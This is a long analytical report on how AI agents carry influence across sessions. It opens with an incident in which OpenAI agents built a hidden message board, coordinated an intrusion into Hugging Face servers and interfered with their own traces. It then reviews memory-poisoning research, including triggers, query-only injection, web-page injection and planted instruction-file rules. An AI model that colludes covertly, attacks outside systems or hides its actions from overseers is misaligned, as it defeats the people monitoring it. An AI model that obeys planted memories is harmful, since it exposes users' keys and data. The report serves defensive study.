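The board had the opposite weakness, because it preserved what agents had posted but not who had read it or what they did next. It also didn't prove who wrote a post, since any agent could post under any name, and at least one impersonated another by accident. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a handle always referred to the same agent, and became more confident only after matching messages to the traces of the agents that wrote them.

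OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the board on 20 July from a part of the cache that held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages. Most of the "zz" items were fragments of larger files, and the investigators reassembled or identified roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

The investigators also had about 1,300 traces, which they call transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The traces didn't record when individual actions happened, so to put the actions in order, the investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but one was off by about nine hours. The estimates are least reliable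 for long stretches in which no agent saw the time.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 traces, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled messages from the board and found 15 about Hugging Face, but they could locate the writer of only 3. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the traces covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI searched instead for all ExploitGym traces from that week that mentioned the board's location. With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had written them, and six more to a likely author.

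Searching for harmful actions tends to find the agents that acted on information from other episodes and to miss the agents that supplied it. Searching for the store's name finds both, but the searcher has to know which store to look for. OpenAI could search by name in August because it had found the board by then.

After joining the two records, the investigators used an AI classifier to pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and to score each read from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed what the reader did. This form of attribution is rough and depends on a model's interpretation of the trace. Nobody removed a message and reran the agents to see what changed. The investigators could not have done so with the internal model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. A faithful replay would also have required the earlier contents of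 the cache and the hundreds of other agents that were changing it.

### How far one agent's assignments travelled

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. At OpenAI's request, the investigators removed part of its name, and they call it PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings. After reading that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected a piece of source code, PHASEONE[big] noted in its reasoning that it did not need to check that code again. It then began assigning work, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Many of the agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on to others.

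Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 traces at random and found that 9 of the agents had at some point received an assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. This is their most direct measure of how far one agent's influence reached. The sample is small and is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

The figure also counts assignments received, even if the agents would have done the work anyway. Many agents were already pursuing the same projects before PHASEONE[big] began to coordinate them. But the figure leaves out agents that used PHASEONE[big]'s ideas or code without receiving an assignment, so it could understate the agent's influence as easily as overstate it.

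Orders seem to have mattered less than shared information in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had a model classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By its count, 97 cited an interest in the grader, and only 25 cited a direct assignment or division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The timing is better evidence that the board caused agents to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Participation was about 20 per cent when one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's servers, and it rose steeply after another agent posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents with different tasks would probably not have joined the attack within the same few hours unless they had been reading the same messages.

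But the investigators had no comparison group. OpenAI selected most of the traces because they mentioned the board, so the investigators could not tell how often agents that never found it attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also reports that agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely both to use the board and to join the attack. Some of the 90 per cent may therefore be due to these differences between agents rather than to what they read on the board.

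### The cost of the reconstruction, and its gaps

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per trace. They used most of the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read material that three people could not have read in that time. The model's reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators spot-checked them but often had to accept what they contained.

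These reports included mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, Wijk and colleagues considered whether it might mislead them deliberately. They noticed no instance of this but doubt they would have caught it. Nearly all their numbers, presumably including the 9 in 30, depend on this kind of analysis.

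The data were also incomplete, as the investigators believe their traces capture a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board. Agents exchanged other messages, though probably far fewer, elsewhere in the cache and on outside services. Some traces were unreliable because agents had interfered with them. OpenAI copied the board a day after agents had regained administrator access to the cache, so agents could have changed messages before the copy was made, though the investigators found only failed attempts.

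Some of the missing activity was lost because containers occasionally reset themselves. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent actions from its trace, but the messages it had posted in the meantime stayed on the board. Two of the 100 messages in the tracing exercise came from a stretch that one agent had lost in this way. Its own notes now reached it as outside input, and its reasoning shows it puzzling over messages it did not remember sending. Those notes were the investigators' best surviving evidence of what the agent had done during the missing stretch.

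Resets erased an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of what agents did after finding the board. Some agents responded by saving copies of their notes to the board so they would survive the next reset. Rolling back an agent without also rolling back its external state undoes only part of what it did.

### Training as a second route

Agents built two new boards on the new server within three days. If agents can influence one another only through what they write, the new server should have cut them off from everything that happened in May and June. They may have had the same idea again, but the earlier board could also have influenced them through the model's weights.

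OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. If W stands for the weights before such an adjustment and W′ for the weights after it, then

W′ = h(W, traces of the training episodes, their scores).

Suppose an agent in May finds a note, learns something useful from it and completes its task. The high score makes the agent's actions more likely in future, including its search for notes. The note has now helped shape W′, and every later episode starts from W′ or its successors, even if someone has deleted the note. A log of the July server would show no read from the old board. Someone who examined the July weights might find a tendency to look for messages in shared places, but would need the training records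 to find out where it came from.

OpenAI states that the internal model behind the July agents trained while the earlier board existed. When it reviewed the model's reasoning during training, it found that agents had, in rare cases, used improvised channels even with OpenAI's official collaboration tool switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that produced the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

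OpenAI infers from this that training "likely" made the idea of using the cache as a message board more obvious to the July agents. The inference is reasonable but not demonstrated. Serious cases could also have risen because the model was getting better at workarounds in general, and OpenAI found that the model's agents increasingly probed their surroundings during training as well.

OpenAI also believes that the habit grew out of training with the official collaboration tool. In that case, the model might have built boards in July even if no agent had left a note in May. The circumstances alone may have been enough to produce the boards, since the agents had impossible tasks and a cache in which they could see one another's downloads. Two separate boards appeared on the same day, which suggests that the idea came easily to these agents, but any of these explanations could account for that.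 The agents switched from files to folder names, which suggests that if anything carried over from training, it was the general idea and not the technique.

This part of the account has no independent check, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The scratch-store experiment cannot settle the question either, because OpenAI does not say which of its other models learned to use improvised channels.

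The simplest experiment would compare a saved copy of the model from before the first notes with the July version. Each would attempt the same impossible tasks many times in a sealed environment with an empty cache, and the experimenters would count how often its agents started a message board. A higher rate in the July version would show that something in the training between the two versions had made message boards more likely, but not that the old board was responsible.

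To isolate the board's effect, OpenAI would have to train the early copy twice on the same tasks, once with a shared cache and once with private caches that kept agents from reading each other's notes. Both versions would keep the official collaboration tool. If the shared-cache version then built boards much more often in the empty test environment, the notes would have had an effect that outlasted them. If the two versions behaved alike, the collaboration tool or the circumstances would better explain the boards.

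Retraining a large model twice is expensive, so OpenAI could begin with records it may already have. It could compare training attempts at the same task to see whether attempts in which an agent used another agent's note scored higher. If they did not, reinforcement is unlikely to have strengthened the habit. OpenAI says it has moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, so this simpler comparison may still be possible, but only OpenAI can make it.

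## Records of past tasks that agents reuse as examples

The agents at OpenAI had to improvise a way to affect later runs, but many agents come with one built in. Their harness saves each finished task as a record that pairs the request with what the agent did, such as the code it wrote to query a database. When a new request arrives, the harness finds the records with the most similar requests and puts them in the context window as worked examples. The model then tends to solve the new task the way it solved the old ones.

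### How the harness picks a record

The harness searches in the same way as a vector memory. The list of numbers for each request is called its embedding, and the model that produces it is called an encoder. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings u and v are is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The harness calculates it for every record and retrieves the K records with the highest values, where K is usually small, such as three or four. The comparison typically covers only the requests, not the solutions, so a wrong solution to an ordinary question is retrieved as readily as a right one.

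*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, treats retrieval as a function ρ of the store Mₖ and the request xₖ, so in episode k the agent reads

cₖ = ρ(Mₖ, xₖ).

A record can therefore sit in the store for months without any effect, until someone makes a request that selects it.

A bad record can also produce more bad records. If the harness stores a wrong solution, the agent may retrieve it for a similar task and repeat the mistake, and the harness may store that result too. If an average of r later tasks retrieve each bad record, the agent copies the mistake with probability c, and the harness stores the result with probability s, then each bad record leads to an average of r × c × s new ones. With invented values of r = 4, c = 0.5 and s = 1, the number of new bad records doubles with each generation. A check that keeps out four in five bad records lowers the product to 0.4,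 and one mistake then leads to about 1.7 bad records in total, including the original. Growth in a real store eventually slows because each task retrieves only K records, so each near-duplicate is retrieved less often as more of them accumulate.

### Self-inflicted errors

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this process without an attacker. They ran three agents, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, through sequences of 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records and retrieves four examples per question. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds using one example. The third agent identifies the type of attack, if any, in network traffic using three examples.

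Each agent always started from the same store, and the researchers changed only the rule for adding records. Under the strictest rule, the harness kept a record only if the result matched the known correct answer. This check stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent, % correct | AgentDriver, % successful | Traffic agent, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
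| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only correct results | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

EHRAgent got three times as many answers right when it stored only correct results as when it stored everything. The weights, the tasks and the starting store were the same, so the difference must have come through what the agent wrote and later read. Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Storing only correct results is hard in practice, because if the right answers were already available, there would be little need for the agent.

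Xiong and colleagues also compared how similar each request was to the retrieved one with how similar the two solutions were. Solutions tended to be more similar when the requests were, a pattern they call experience-following. This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Nearly identical requests usually have nearly identical right answers, so an agent that ignored its records would show some of the same pattern.

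A further test with AgentDriver is better evidence. The researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent performed better with the corrected paths from the start. When the harness stored everything, or every record a language model approved, the gap widened as the run went on, as one would expect if errors in stored records were leading to new errors. Under the strict rule the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent was doing slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones. This surprised Xiong and colleagues, and it suggests that a correct record isn't always the most useful example.

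Their results with rules for deleting records support the same conclusion. One rule removes records that few or no tasks have retrieved over a set period. With strict addition, it cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 302 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Another rule removes records that at least five tasks have retrieved if those tasks went badly on average. This raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent and the traffic agent's from 63.3 to 67.7. But when a language model did the judging, the same rule lowered the traffic agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, apparently because the judge removed useful examples.

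This rule's average is only a rough guide to a record's effect, since a good record that happens to match difficult tasks will also have a poor average. The rule also deletes bad records late. After five tasks have used one, the store may contain five copies of its mistake, and deleting the original does not remove them.

### One user's convention in another user's answer

Some records are right for the user who prompted them but wrong for another user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a patient database. One user asks for a count of last year's patients and gets the correct answer, 0. A colleague asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The harness stores this exchange in a memory that all users share. A third user then asks the original question, meaning the calendar year, and wrongly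 gets 2. The answer looks normal, so this user has no reason to question it.

Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the later user's task with and without the earlier exchange in the store. This changes a single write, so it tests causation directly. They used EHRAgent with two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and a separate assistant that serves a whole Slack workspace. With GPT-4o, the earlier exchange changed the result in 60 per cent of runs on MIMIC-III, 71 per cent on eICU and 57 per cent on Slack.

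The researchers wrote the conventions by hand and paired each with up to three related tasks, all of which the agent got right without the earlier exchange. The rates therefore measure how easily a convention spreads once a related request comes along, not how often colleagues in a real office would mislead one another.

The kind of store affected which conventions spread. EHRAgent retrieves records that each contain a question, background knowledge and the code used to answer the question, so a retrieved record can include a redefined term or a rounding rule. The Slack assistant receives the whole conversation history every time, with no selection by similarity. It adopted redefined terms in 83 per cent of runs, but rules about rounding or formatting changed its results in only 20 per cent, probably because such details rarely determine whether a Slack message is correct.

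Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each exchange before storage to remove anything specific to one user. This cut contamination from 57 to 6 per cent on Slack, but only from 71 to 33 per cent on eICU. Records that contain working code are harder to clean, because one user's rule can remain in the code after the rewriting removes it from the text.

Telling the model whose preference is whose doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a shared memory that labeled each preference with its user's name, along with a prompt that gave priority to the current user's preferences. Agents still adopted another user's naming conventions in code, and in service tasks they applied another user's preferences, such as a hot drink or a business-class seat.

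Keeping each user's entries separate works better. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which an agent disclosed one user's information to another because the search covered everyone's entries. Splitting the store by user, or checking who owned each entry, prevented this. However, users then no longer learn from one another's solved tasks, which is usually why a team shares a store.

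A log of the third user's session would probably include the retrieved record, so a reviewer could find the 12-month reading there. The record would look like an ordinary worked example from the agent's past. The reviewer could not tell from the log that the definition was one colleague's choice unless the harness had also stored the name of the user who had asked.

### Planted records

Attackers can also exploit an agent's reuse of stored records. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for protecting agent memory, distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who write to the store directly, those who only send the agent queries, and those who leave text in web pages or files for it to read.

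In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds a few records directly to the store and uses the encoder to search for a trigger phrase. Adding this phrase to any request moves the request's embedding away from those of ordinary requests and close to those of the planted records, which also contain the phrase. Across three agents, requests with the trigger retrieved planted records 82 per cent of the time and led to the harmful outcome 63 per cent of the time. (The attack success rate given in the abstract, above 80 per cent, is closer to the retrieval figure.) Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1 per cent. But the attacker needs write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into the victim's request.

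*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent with a shared store. The attacker asks about patient A and adds text that leads the agent to look up patient B instead, and the harness stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats this with less and less added text. The agent keeps making the substitution because it now has its own earlier exchanges as examples. Eventually the store contains plain questions about patient A with solutions that use patient B's data, and the agent retrieves them when a doctor asks about patient A.

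This is deliberate error propagation, since each bad record helps produce the next. A trace of the doctor's session would contain the final records but not the series of requests that produced them. Checking whether users were satisfied before storing a record would not help much, because the attacker is the user in the sessions that produce the bad records and can approve the results.

The first version of the paper reported that over 95 per cent of injection attempts succeeded and that the attack then worked more than 70 per cent of the time on most datasets. The current version gives averages of 98.2 per cent for injection and 76.8 per cent for attack success. Attack success ranges from 57 per cent for EHRAgent on MIMIC-III to 99 per cent for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

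### What happened when the store contained correct records

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-tested MINJA on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They first attacked it with an empty store, then repeated the attack with six correct records already in place, four of them general medical queries and two about the targeted patient. They also varied the number of attack queries and the number of records retrieved.

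| Correct records in store beforehand | Attack queries | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six correct records were enough to stop nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three examples. With GPT-4o-mini, the three retrieved examples were mostly correct records about the same patient. When the agent retrieved more examples, they included planted records again. With Llama, the agent still produced and stored nearly all the poisoned records, but its later answers did not follow them. Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the pattern set by the correct examples instead. The six records may not fully explain the Llama result, because its store also accumulated records from earlier attempts,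 while the baseline store was wiped each time.

The two studies differ in several other ways. Dong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4, with fifteen attack queries in most tests and nine targets per dataset. The re-evaluation used smaller models, two to four attack queries, one pair of patients and one question. It also compared requests by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Under this measure, any text an attacker adds to a question moves it further from the doctor's plain version.

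The contents of the store probably matter most. In Dong and colleagues' main tests, the other users' queries never mentioned the targeted patient, drug or product, so the planted records had little competition. When the team raised the number of these unrelated queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 69 to 31 per cent on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80 per cent on eICU and in the shopping tests. The researchers suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar in structure, so even questions about other patients can displace the planted records.

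Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. Only records that resemble the doctor's question compete with the planted ones, so this is plausible for patients whom staff ask about often. But the agent may have no correct record of a patient who arrived this morning, however large the store is.

Screening records before storage gave mixed results. Sunil and colleagues used a language model to help assign each candidate record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of those were poisoned. Xiong and colleagues' automatic judges also approved too many bad results, even without an attacker.

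### From one website to another

MINJA works only if several users share a memory store. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) present eTAMP, an attack that reaches agents through the web pages they visit, so a private store offers no protection. According to Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory*, the agents tested with eTAMP keep the raw traces of earlier tasks as their memory. When an agent views a page that contains the attacker's text, that text therefore enters its memory as part of its own history and can take effect during a later task on a different website.

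AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that viewing a single manipulated product page is enough for the attack to work, and that agents became up to eight times more susceptible when clicks failed or text was garbled. That multiple does not show how often the attack worked, because eight times a very small rate may still be small. Zou and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, so the weakness is not confined to the older models in the MINJA studies.

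The evidence of the manipulation would be in the earlier task's trace, and in whatever part of that trace the harness put into the later task's context. The later task's browsing history would contain no visit to the manipulated page, and an investigator who checked only the site where the agent misbehaved would find nothing wrong with it.

### Why tests on unrelated tasks find nothing

Suppose a harness retrieves the K records most similar to each request, and someone adds a record to the store. If the new record is among the K most similar to a given request, the agent reads it. Otherwise, the agent reads the same records as before, and a tester could repeat that request a thousand times without finding any sign of the new record.

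On questions that did not mention the target, the MINJA attack lowered performance by less than two percentage points on average for three of its four datasets. On the fourth, a set of multiple-choice questions, performance fell by ten points, probably because planted records had displaced useful examples. An agent under attack by either MINJA or AgentPoison would most likely have passed a routine test.

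Random testing is an inefficient way to find such a record. If one request in 200 retrieves it, 100 randomly chosen requests have a 61 per cent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes about 600 requests, and they must resemble what users really ask. A standard test suite may include no questions about the patient concerned.

However, the search ranks records by relative similarity, so a nearly empty store will return its three closest records even if none is close to the request. A bad record can also affect other kinds of request if the agent copies it into new records that match them. Some stored content bypasses the search, such as the Slack assistant's history, always-loaded instruction files, and the user facts that some assistants add to every conversation.

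*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that an unrelated request can set off, which seems to conflict with agents retrieving records by their similarity to the request. One possible explanation is that the study covers session context and reusable skills as well as memory, and these may reach the model without a search for similar records. Another is that a request can be unrelated to the session in which the attacker planted the content but still resemble the content itself.

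A better test is to take each record in the store, write a few requests that resemble it, and run them with and without the record in place, much as Yang and colleagues did with their hand-written conventions. This would also have a good chance of catching AgentPoison, because the planted record contains the trigger phrase and an ordinary test suite almost certainly does not.

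## False memories planted in assistants and coding agents

A poisoned task record has no effect until someone makes a similar request, but other kinds of stored state can take effect without one. Chat assistants save facts about their users, such as a dietary restriction or a preferred airline, and coding agents keep a project's rules in text files. If an attacker plants a false entry in one of these stores, the number of sessions it can influence depends largely on how the store's contents reach the context window.

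Agents usually load a saved fact only when they retrieve it, but they always load an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or SOUL.md (a file used by OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent). The instruction file is therefore a causal ancestor of every later session, though a planted rule about credit cards probably makes no difference to a session about sorting algorithms.

The loading rule also affects what a log contains. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) compares two ways of delivering the same kind of poisoned example. In one, the agent received it from a call to a memory-search tool. In the other, the harness put it directly into the context, and the searchable store was empty when the run began. The direct delivery left no retrieval record because the agent had not asked for anything, so a monitor that looks for suspicious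 retrievals would have had nothing to examine. If the log keeps the whole prompt, a reviewer can still find the text but may not be able to tell that it came from memory.

### Four routes into the store

A hostile web page usually cannot write to an agent's memory directly, so the attacker needs the agent to do it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines its content.

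In an explicit write, the agent reads an instruction to save something and stores it as given. In a policy-driven write, the developer has instructed the agent in advance to save anything important, and the model determines what qualifies. An attacker can exploit a policy-driven write without giving a command, by supplying a false statement that looks worth saving.

Compaction is consolidation that starts automatically, for example when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window or a session ends. An attacker can trigger it by supplying enough text, and can repeat a claim so that the model treats it as important. The remaining channel is the skill, a reusable set of steps that some agents write after finishing a task. A hostile step in the task can become part of the skill. If the agent later revises its skills, it may treat every error-free run as evidence that the hostile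 step belongs there.

An explicit memory write can appear in the session's trace as a tool call that contains the attacker's own words, but a write by compaction may be missing from the trace and may not keep the attacker's wording.

Dash and colleagues tested these channels with MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases in which an agent comes across hostile text in a file, an email, a web page or a similar source. They ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both on GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, a judge model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. The researchers then asked a related question in a new session, and the judge checked whether the response followed the instruction. In the table, "followed" counts only cases in which the agent had stored the instruction.

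| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw stored | OpenClaw followed | HERMES stored | HERMES followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save | Explicit | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user says yes | Explicit | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | Policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past task | Policy | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
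| Hostile step in a skill | Procedure | – | – | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two stages for each attack, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 43 per cent against HERMES and 5 per cent against OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same weights, so the difference must come from the software around the model. Dash and colleagues point out that HERMES saves information more readily. It also copies its stored memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) when each session begins, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

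The comparison supports the idea that automatic loading makes a false memory more dangerous, but it doesn't isolate the effect of loading. The agents also differ in their prompts and in how they write memories, so the stored text itself may have been more persuasive in HERMES. A cleaner test would run HERMES twice from the same poisoned memory, once with automatic loading on and once with it off. MPBench also asked only related follow-up questions, so it didn't test unrelated sessions, where automatic loading makes the biggest difference to what the model reads. The researchers simplified the delivery of emails, Slack messages and web pages by placing the hostile text beside the user's request, labeled as untrusted.

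PromptArmor, the best of the four hostile-instruction filters tested, caught 84 per cent of the attacks with recognisable commands or similar patterns, but only 42.5 per cent of those disguised as ordinary facts or past experience. A false statement about a company's Wi-Fi policy, for example, contains no command to detect and may be worded just like a true one.

### Saved facts: stored, retrieved and acted on

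Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied false memories about a user, such as an invented preference for a brand of drink. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to process. The researchers had one language model propose wording for the hostile part of the document and another criticise the failures, until they had templates that could hold almost any false memory. They tested the templates on 700 pairs of documents and goals. The goal was to change the assistant's conversation in 500 pairs and an agent's use of its tools in the other 200.

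The researchers then started a new session without the document, put the false memory among ordinary ones, and gave the assistant a related or unrelated request. A separate model selected the relevant memories, and a judge decided whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the false one. The table gives the results when the assistant wrote memories with its own tool, and then how often it acted on a false memory that had reached its context during a related request.

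| Model | Stored, conversation | Stored, tool use | Acted on, conversation | Acted on, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

For related requests, the separate model retrieved the false memory 90 to 98 per cent of the time. For unrelated requests, it did so 3 to 8 per cent of the time in the conversational tests and 13 to 18 per cent in the tool-use tests. Even when the model retrieved the memory for an unrelated request, the assistant rarely acted on it. In related tool-use tasks, the assistant acted on the retrieved memory 60 to 89 per cent of the time, a range the paper's introduction wrongly describes as a retrieval rate.

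If one session in twenty concerns the subject of the false memory, the memory would enter roughly 10 per cent of all sessions at the average retrieval rates for the conversational tests, while an always-loaded file enters every session. Slightly more than half of the sessions that retrieve the memory would be unrelated to it, and in unrelated sessions the false memory almost never changed the conversation. This comparison depends on the product. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing all its saved memories in the context, so a saved fact there works much like a line in an always-loaded file.

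Every model received the same false memories in the later stage, so the last two columns include memories that a model would probably not have stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60 per cent of the related tool-use memories it received, but it had seldom stored such memories when it read the hostile documents. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of related conversations and 3 to 66 per cent of related tool-use tasks, depending on the model. It succeeded in at most 5 per cent of unrelated requests.

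The document was no longer available in the new session, which is good evidence that the influence came through memory. How often the memory changed behaviour is less certain, because the judge looked for behaviour that matched the false memory, and an assistant might sometimes recommend the same product without it. The very low rates for unrelated requests make frequent accidental matches less likely, but a related request gives the assistant more opportunities for one. Running each related request with and without the memory would show how often the memory made the difference.

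The storage rate also depends on the document format and memory tools a model is given. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 those of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant, its storage rate fell. Studying GPT-5.5's weights alone would therefore not have been enough to predict how often a product built on it would store a false memory. Claude still resisted the tool-use attacks under more permissive setups, which suggests that its training contributed to its resistance.

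Access to a model's internal computation is more useful while the model is reading the hostile document. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models to distinguish hostile documents from ordinary ones. The best classifiers using a single layer's activations ranked a random hostile document above a random ordinary one 93 to 99 per cent of the time. But these signals occur in the session when the memory is written, and the document that produces them is gone by the time the memory takes effect.

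The researchers also took some attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts with ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Claude and 22 of 25 with Kimi. Because the attacks were already known to succeed, these figures confirm that the method works on real products but don't estimate how often a new attack would work. Better instructions to the assistant reduced the storage rate to nearly zero for some models. On Kimi, however, an attack adapted to the best of these instructions raised the rate for conversational goals from 6 to 65 per cent.

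### Instruction files in Claude Code and Codex

Gadgil and colleagues started one stage later, with the hostile instruction already in a file. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They planted three rules. The first, in an always-loaded file, was to make new code print the user's private login key. The second, in a file of coding preferences, was to use an outdated library with known security flaws. The third, in a file of general behaviour rules, was to recommend a particular credit card. The last two files entered the context only if the agent opened them.

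In each trial, the agent did an ordinary task. Longer trials had three sessions. The first and third tasks could reveal the attack, and the second was an unrelated or neutral task during which the agent might tidy its files. Each session started with a fresh context, but changes to the workspace carried over. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the attack's success rate in a single session, and the second is the share of three-session trials that ended with the planted rule still in the files. Every percentage comes from ten trials.

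| Model | Print a private key | Install an outdated library | Recommend a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Opus never obeyed the rule about the private key. It flagged the rule as unsafe but didn't remove it from the file. It usually did the same with the credit-card rule, asking the user whether to delete it. Leaving the user's files unchanged is defensible, but it means that the next session starts from the same poisoned state and might run on a weaker model, perhaps because the user is close to a usage limit. Someone who read only the Opus trace would miss this risk and conclude that the attack had failed.

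An attack can also spread beyond the file where it began. In the three-session trials, Haiku obeyed the private-key rule in 60 per cent of first tasks and 100 per cent of second tasks. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first task left the key-printing code in a program, and that Haiku seemed less suspicious of the code when it found it already in the project in the later session. *MemoryDojo* calls the survival of the original entry persistence and its spread into new or rewritten entries propagation. Both happened here, so deleting the rule after the first session would have left the code in the program, where it could still influence later sessions.

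For the outdated library, the second-task success rate understates the harm because it counts only new harmful actions. Haiku's rate fell from 80 to 10 per cent only because the library was still installed from the first session, so Haiku did not install it again.

GPT-5.2 never installed the library, but in one example it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md and told the user to do the installation. The requirement had been in a file that a session might never open, and it was now also in one that every session loads. A test that checked only whether the agent ran the installation command would have counted this as a successful defence.

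Defensive rules can persist in the same way. Both Codex models sometimes replaced the private-key rule with their own rule against exposing secrets, which later sessions would then load. When Opus explained why it rejected the credit-card rule, it also cited another file that required brand-neutral advice. Such explanations are weak evidence, but this one suggests that an entry's effect can depend on what else is in the store.

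Trials with two different attacks support the same conclusion. When the library rule came first, Opus installed the library in 70 per cent of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50 per cent. When it came after the private-key rule, neither model installed it in any trial. The researchers suggest that the private-key attack, which was more obvious, made the models suspicious. Since each session had a fresh context and the weights did not change, any suspicion must have come from something in the workspace. For Opus, a clear candidate is the private-key rule, which was still in its always-loaded file at the end of all ten trials.

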